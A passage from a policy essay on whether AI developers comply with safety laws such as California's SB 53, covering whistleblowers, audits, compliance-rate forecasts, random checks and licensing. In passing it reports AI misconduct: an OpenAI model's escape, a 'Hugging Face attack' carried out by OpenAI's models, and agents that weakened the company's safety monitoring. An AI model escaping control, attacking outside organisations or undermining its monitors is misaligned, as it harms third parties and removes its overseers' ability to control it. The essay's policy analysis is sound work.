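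Other California law fills part of the gap by protecting employees in general who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. But much of the AI conduct that worries people isn't clearly illegal. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn the state about the escape in July would have been describing an event that, according to state officials, the company had no duty to report. SB 53's special protection matters in such cases because it also covers serious dangers that break no rule, so a narrow definition of who qualifies does the most harm in these cases.

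Illinois will require large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels and will prohibit retaliation. Certified Safe recommends stronger federal protection for the industry's whistleblowers, though it considers this less urgent than better tests and better tracking of computing power. Extending protection costs the state very little, so there seems to be little reason to delay it. A law can protect reports to authorities without protecting disclosures to competitors or the press, which would limit the usual worry that employees will leak trade secrets or report trivial matters.

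Embedded evaluators could give employees another way to raise concerns. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's arrangement comes close to this, but an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list can't discuss anything substantive with Apollo without the company knowing.

### Are audits too expensive, too scarce or too easy to capture?

Cost is a weak objection to audits of frontier developers. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Developers have better reason to worry about leaks of valuable secrets and about senior staff spending weeks answering questions. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the company's own computers and publishing conclusions instead of raw evidence. The cost objection is stronger for small providers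 of high-risk systems in Europe and for employers in New York. Regulators there could audit a random sample each year, and the Danish letters suggest that the announcement alone would improve the conduct of some firms that are never audited.

The shortage of qualified people is more serious. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI and spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An auditor that relies on such tools may also be using a model made by the company it is auditing.

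Even a team of six evaluators could deter an AI developer from cutting corners on any training run or incident if they picked which ones to examine at random and the developer couldn't influence the choice. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR arrangement, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects such a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He is right that six people can't read everything, but Gujarat's re-checkers didn't measure everything either. They visited a random fifth, and nobody knew in advance which fifth. The agreements with OpenAI give up much of the advantage of random checks because they fix each assessor's scope in advance.

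More auditors will probably appear once Illinois requires developers to hire them, and the 2028 start date leaves a year to train some. But demand could grow faster than the supply of skilled auditors, as may have happened with New York's bias audits.

Auditor capture means that an auditor comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Evaluators depend on developers for access, move in the same professional circles and may later want to work for them. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that capture can be reduced, because it improved the reports of auditors who were still misreporting elsewhere. Capture seems to depend a good deal on the terms of the job, which a legislature can change.

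Random assignment, though, needs several auditors who can do the same work, and frontier AI may have only a few. If a state chose at random among four organisations, a developer would deal with the same ones repeatedly, and an organisation that profited from consulting for developers could still lose that business by displeasing them. Until there are more auditors, the repeat checks from the Gujarat reform may be more practical than random assignment. A state could hire one evaluator to redo part of another's audit and pay both from a fund that no developer controls.

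## Can a government predict compliance well enough to plan on it?

A government that can't check everything has to make assumptions about the conduct it doesn't see. California's emergency planners, for example, might assume that a developer will tell them within 15 days if one of its models escapes and injures someone. To know how far they can rely on this, they would need to predict how many developers will comply, with which duties, how thoroughly and for how long.

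Every well-known developer that clearly has to publish a safety framework under SB 53 seems to have done so. That gives planners little basis for predicting whether developers follow their frameworks, or what commitments the frameworks will contain in 2028.

How accurate a compliance forecast must be depends on the decision. Suppose a state is considering a stricter rule that would prevent violations of a certain duty and cost society $100 million a year. A year with a violation carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. A violation costs $500 million on average, so the rule is worth adopting if the chance of a violation in a given year is above 20%. A forecast that puts this chance at 0% to 10% is enough to reject the rule, and a much less precise forecast of 40% to 70% is enough to adopt it, but a forecast of 5% to 50% doesn't settle the matter. If the accident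 would do $500 billion of damage, the rule is worth adopting once the chance of a violation passes 2%, and few forecasts could show that the chance is lower than that.

### How much do the measured rates narrow the forecast?

The table lists the main compliance rates from AI and other fields, sorted by how much of a burden each duty places on the firm and how easily outsiders can see a violation. The burden includes any harm to the firm from publishing a document.

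| Kind of duty | Duty | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and visible | Describe models' abilities (White House promise) | 16 companies | 100% |
| Cheap and visible | Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | Well-known developers that clearly must; no official list exists | Apparently 100% |
| Cheap and visible | Publish a safety framework (Seoul promise), by November 2025 | 20 signatories | 60% |
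| Visible but costly or revealing | Publish a training-data summary (EU), December 2026 | 80 summaries plus 46 models without one | About 63% |
| Visible but costly or revealing | Publish hospital prices in both required forms, 2024 | All US hospitals, estimated from 100 | 54% |
| Visible but costly or revealing | The same, late 2021 | More than 5,000 hospitals | 5.7% |
| Visible but costly or revealing | Report clinical trial results on time | 13,914 trials due by September 2022 | 41.5% |
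| Visible but costly or revealing | Publish safety evaluations (White House promise) | 16 companies | 31% |
| Visible but costly or revealing | Offer a proper complaints procedure (Safe Harbor), 2008 | 1,109 members | 31% |
| Visible but costly or revealing | Post a bias audit (New York City), late 2023 | 391 employers, an unknown share of them covered | 4.6% |
| Hard to see | Have no major violation (Norwegian pollution rules) | Inspections from 1997 to 2002 | 88% |
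| Hard to see | Have no violation at all (same rules) | The same inspections | 21% |
| Hard to see | Have no violation (Norwegian product rules) | Importers that officials visited at random | 46% |
| Hard to see | Protect model weights (White House promise) | Average score of 16 companies, published evidence only | 17% (23% in the study's full results) |

Compliance rates across all duties run from under 5% to 100%, too wide a range for planning. For easy, visible duties, the range is 60% to 100%. Even 60% is probably too low for leading developers, because some of the Seoul signatories without a framework may not be building anything near the frontier. A government can reasonably plan on receiving this kind of document from the companies it most wants to hear from.

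For duties that are visible but costly or revealing, compliance still ranges from 5% to 63%. The lowest figure has an unknown denominator, and the next lowest comes from the first year of the hospital rule. Leaving out those two narrows the range to 31% to 63%, though the stricter test that campaigners applied to hospitals in late 2024 would lower the bottom of the range to 21%. Sorting duties this way hardly helps predict compliance when conduct is hard to see. The same Norwegian inspections give a rate of 88% or 21%, depending on whether minor violations count.

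The sorting also benefits from hindsight. In August 2025 a forecaster would probably have put the EU's short training-data summary among the easy, visible duties, and would have been badly wrong about the largest developers. A better forecaster would have asked who could use the document against the company. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that developers may rationally break a transparency rule if obeying it would expose them to more serious copyright or privacy liability. Violating California's training-data law, AB 2013, can bring a civil penalty of up to $2,500, which is tiny compared with what a copyright lawsuit can cost. A government can ask who could use a disclosure against the developer before the duty takes effect, and the answer is more useful for predicting compliance than the length of the form.

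Most of the compliance rates come from non-binding promises or from other industries. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. There have been more incidents to study since then, but no court has interpreted SB 53.

### Why might a reliable average not be enough?

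Even if a government knew the average compliance rate exactly, it could still misjudge the danger because SB 53 covers so few companies, about five to eight according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

Suppose each of six developers meets a duty with probability 0.9. If they act independently, the chance that all six comply is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If they always comply or fail together, all six comply 90% of the time and none complies the other 10%. The expected number of compliant developers is 5.4 in both cases.

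| Outcome | Developers act independently | Developers move together |
|---|---|---|
| All six comply | 53% | 90% |
| Exactly one violates | 35% | 0% |
| Two to five violate | 11% | 0% |
| None complies | 0.0001% | 10% |

Whether it is worse for developers to act independently or to move together depends on the purpose of the duty. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, for instance by letting someone steal a model that can help make a weapon, the government should care most about the chance of at least one violation. That chance is 47% if developers act independently and 10% if they move together. But if the government relies on incident reports to learn about a danger common to all models, one honest developer may be enough to warn it. The chance that every developer stays silent is about one in a million if they act independently and 10% if they move together.

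The six developers' decisions are probably partly linked. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all six abandon a duty for a shared reason, such as seeing the market leader abandon it without consequences. Otherwise, each decides independently and has a 94.7% chance of complying. Each developer's overall compliance rate is still 90%, but there is a 69% chance that all six comply and a 5% chance that none does. One year's compliance rate isn't enough to tell whether, or how strongly, their decisions are linked.

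There is some evidence that leading developers move together on expensive promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that four leading companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development, and that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each wanted other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none committed to going first. All four companies also gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. They may have been responding to the same customers and politics rather than to one another, but either explanation would make a government's forecast less reliable.

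An average can hide large differences between developers. In the institute's summer index, overall scores ranged from 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (an F) for Mistral. Suppose five developers each have a 98% chance of complying and the sixth has a 50% chance. The expected number of compliant developers is 5.4, the same as when all six have a 90% chance, but the chance that all six comply is 45%. If an inspector brought the weakest developer up to 98%, that chance would rise to 89%. When all six start at 90%, bringing one of them up to 98% raises the chance only from 53% to 58%. Knowing which developer is weakest can therefore be more useful than knowing the average precisely.

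One violation by a developer with an exceptionally dangerous model could matter more than ten by a small competitor. So far, the companies with the most capable models have mostly received the best safety scores, which is reassuring. But OpenAI came second in the index, and its models carried out the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack did not have to be reported under SB 53, so even a perfect forecast of compliance would not have predicted it.

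### Why can past rates mislead?

Compliance changes as firms learn how a law works in practice. In the laboratory experiment on leverage, lightly inspected students complied less as they gained experience. Enforcement can raise compliance, as the fines on American paper mills did. Developers also learn how officials interpret the law. Before August 2026, a cautious developer might have reported an escape like OpenAI's. It now knows that the state doesn't think such a report is necessary, so it may report less without complying any less.

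Competition can also make a past compliance rate useless for prediction. A developer that delayed a launch when a month's delay cost $4 million may not do so when it costs $40 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Google DeepMind employee, quoted by Business Insider, who doubted that voluntary restraint would spread, since only the leaders are in a position to ease off. The employee asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. If the employee is right, compliance with expensive duties should be lowest among developers trying to catch up, and could fall among the leaders if their lead shrinks.

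The rules will also change, starting with the New York and Illinois laws in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on safety frameworks in state bills, including one in Michigan, but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A developer deciding how much to spend on compliance has to guess which of these laws will survive.

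Under a self-certified rule, the developer can also change the standard. Google DeepMind's framework once tied a threshold for automated AI research to a specific example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Zhu found that a later version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had sharpened its definitions. A developer could comply every year with a framework that required less and less. SB 53 requires developers to justify revisions, but this doesn't seem to have made the revisions easier to follow so far. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in those completed afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so the increase may mean nothing, but there is no sign of the improvement legislators might have expected.

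Finally, a developer may break a rule without anyone at the company deciding to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation normally assumes firms can foresee and control the risks of their activities, and that AI agents weaken both assumptions. The agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring in October were apparently following routine instructions. The economic models of compliance describe what a firm chooses to do. As agents do more of a developer's work, the developer's compliance will also depend on how reliably the agents follow its instructions, which could change with every new AI model.

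### Should severe risks rest on rules that firms may not obey?

People who agree that compliance is hard to predict still disagree about what to do. Supporters of "trust but verify" would start with disclosure and use what the state learns to write better rules. The phrase comes from a group of experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommends policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. It also recommends that policymakers adapt the thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers, and replace the measure a threshold uses if it stops working.

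Supporters' best argument for a disclosure law is that it can be valuable even when firms obey it imperfectly. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise over GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published its framework. Even a vague framework shows legislators which promises a company is unwilling to make. In their November report for Carnegie, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say it should not be the last. They want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

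Incident reports are less useful if firms leave out more of the serious incidents than the minor ones. Suppose developers have 90 minor incidents and 10 serious ones in a year, and report 80% of the minor ones but only 20% of the serious ones. The state receives 74 reports, so compliance looks fairly good. But only two of the reports (2.7%) concern serious incidents, when the true share is 10%, so a legislator who relied on them would underestimate that share by almost three-quarters. A "trust but verify" approach therefore depends heavily on verification, and SB 53 provides much less of it than the experts recommended. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and concludes that it only requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, while the principles call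 for verified compliance.

Another approach relies less on prediction. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only when a firm doesn't cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid, with advice and warnings at the base, then fines and criminal penalties, and the loss of a licence at the top. Most firms never get beyond the base because they know the penalties get harsher. The regulator doesn't have to guess in advance which firms are honest, because it can judge them by how they respond.

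Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a form of self-regulation much like SB 53, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state punishes violations. The crucial difference is that their regulator must approve the rules first and can send back any that are too lax, which California cannot do. California also lacks most of the steps in their enforcement pyramid. It has little between a friendly letter and a fine of at most $1 million, and it had to turn to other laws when it wanted something stronger. The European Commission has many more steps, from informal dialogues and requests for documents to large fines and orders to withdraw a model.

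Responsive regulation works best when firms break rules often and the results are not too disastrous, because the regulator has to see how a firm responds to one sanction before it tries the next. Norway's environmental agency could start with a warning letter over a badly kept record, but a government may not get a second chance if a developer loses control of a model that can help kill thousands of people.

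Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation is a useful first step but probably not enough for frontier models. Their options include a supervisory authority that can penalise violations and a licence that developers would need before deploying a model, or before developing one. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so doubts about self-regulation aren't limited to the industry's opponents.

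*Certified Safe* describes how approval might work, based mainly on the certification of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would set the model's requirements, and the two sides would agree on experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would verify the results before allowing the model on the market. The report also describes an American drug company that in 1937 checked a new medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison and killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. The company had chosen the wrong checks, and a developer that writes its own safety framework can make the same mistake.

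Approval would largely remove null compliance, because a company that released a powerful model without a licence would obviously be breaking the law. But it wouldn't make compliance fully predictable. A developer could still use an unapproved model internally, and the regulator would depend partly on the developer's own evidence, as the FAA did with Boeing. Licensing only releases would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Anderljung and colleagues mention precedents for regulating earlier stages. In the US, experimental aircraft need special certification even for test flights, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

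*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a middle course between disclosure and licensing, in which federal agencies would set and enforce minimum safety standards. It also praises the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators had passed by then, because it barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A state can enforce such a ban even if a company has promised nothing in its framework, but someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

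The main argument against early strict rules is that regulators may choose the wrong ones and be unable to get rid of them. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that premature rules could become rigid, burden safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026, propose preparing to regulate instead. Governments would build expertise and the ability to test models, collect information, protect whistleblowers and write definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost taxpayers money but impose only negligible burdens on AI companies. They also argue that a government that waits for unmistakable danger before building this capacity will probably be too late.

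The fear of locking in mistakes is reasonable, but weak rules can become entrenched too. New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so fixing a gap in that definition now means amending three laws separately. Starting with a weak rule is safer if governments decide in advance when and how to strengthen it.

### How can a state plan without a reliable forecast?

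A state can rely on some parts of a law more than others. It can plan on leading developers publishing the documents the law requires, and arrange for staff to read them. But it should treat a safety framework as a statement of intent. If an emergency plan works only when developers follow their frameworks, the state needs a backup in case one doesn't.

A government should heavily discount a company's own claims about its internal conduct. Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that a developer has followed its framework. A developer that has followed it will always say so, but one that hasn't will also say so 90% of the time. The claim should then raise the officials' estimate only to 72%. If they instead used an outside check that exposes 80% of violations and never wrongly accuses anyone, a clean result would raise their estimate from 70% to 92%.

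Random checks can also estimate how often developers comply. With only six developers, a regulator could cover all of them by taking a random sample of each one's decisions, such as model launches, suspected incidents or changes to safeguards. A developer that broke the rules in 10% of cases would have only a 4% chance of passing 30 random checks. But one that broke them in 1% of cases would pass all 30 about 74% of the time, and the regulator would need around 300 checks to be similarly confident of catching it. Sampling can therefore detect habitual violations, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare, disastrous one. The European Commission could probably do some of this with its existing powers to demand documents, while California would need a new law.

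Officials can roughly estimate the number of unreported incidents without inspecting developers. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, and victims and researchers independently discover 10, four of which are among the 40. Developers seem to have reported 40% of incidents, which suggests a true total of about 100. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover reported and unreported incidents. But developers have more reason to report an incident that outsiders may discover anyway, so the estimate would probably overstate the share of incidents they report.

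A state can also track changes in developers' promises. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthened or weakened it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must already give the AI Office each updated framework within five business days, so the office could compare the versions itself. A compliance rate would be more informative if officials knew whether the standard had changed.

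The hardest part is deciding when evidence of poor compliance should lead to a stricter rule. SB 53 requires California to revisit the law every year, as The Next Web notes, but a review doesn't oblige anyone to act. Legislators could instead write the consequence into the law. For example, a developer would have to submit its framework for approval if an inspector found three or more violations in 30 random checks. A developer that broke the rules in 2% of cases would face this requirement only about 2% of the time, while one that broke them in 20% of cases would face it about 96% of the time. If a single violation were enough, the developer with the 2% violation rate would face it 45% of the time.

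A single serious event should be enough to trigger the stricter rule. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 offers a possible definition of "serious", covering model conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would presumably have met it. Legislators should be careful about basing a trigger on developers' own incident reports, because a company could then avoid the stricter rule by reporting less. Violations found by inspectors and incidents discovered by victims are safer triggers.

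With an automatic trigger, supporters of a stricter rule also don't have to pass a new law after an accident, against the opposition of some of the richest companies in the world. Instead, opponents have to repeal a rule that has already taken effect. They may succeed, and developers may expect them to, but repealing a safety rule just after a company has violated it is probably harder than blocking a new one.

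A trigger for a stricter rule is an empty threat if the state can't apply that rule. If three failed checks meant a developer needed prior approval, the state would need people ready to judge the developer's evidence, perhaps within weeks. It would have to hire them before knowing whether they would be needed.
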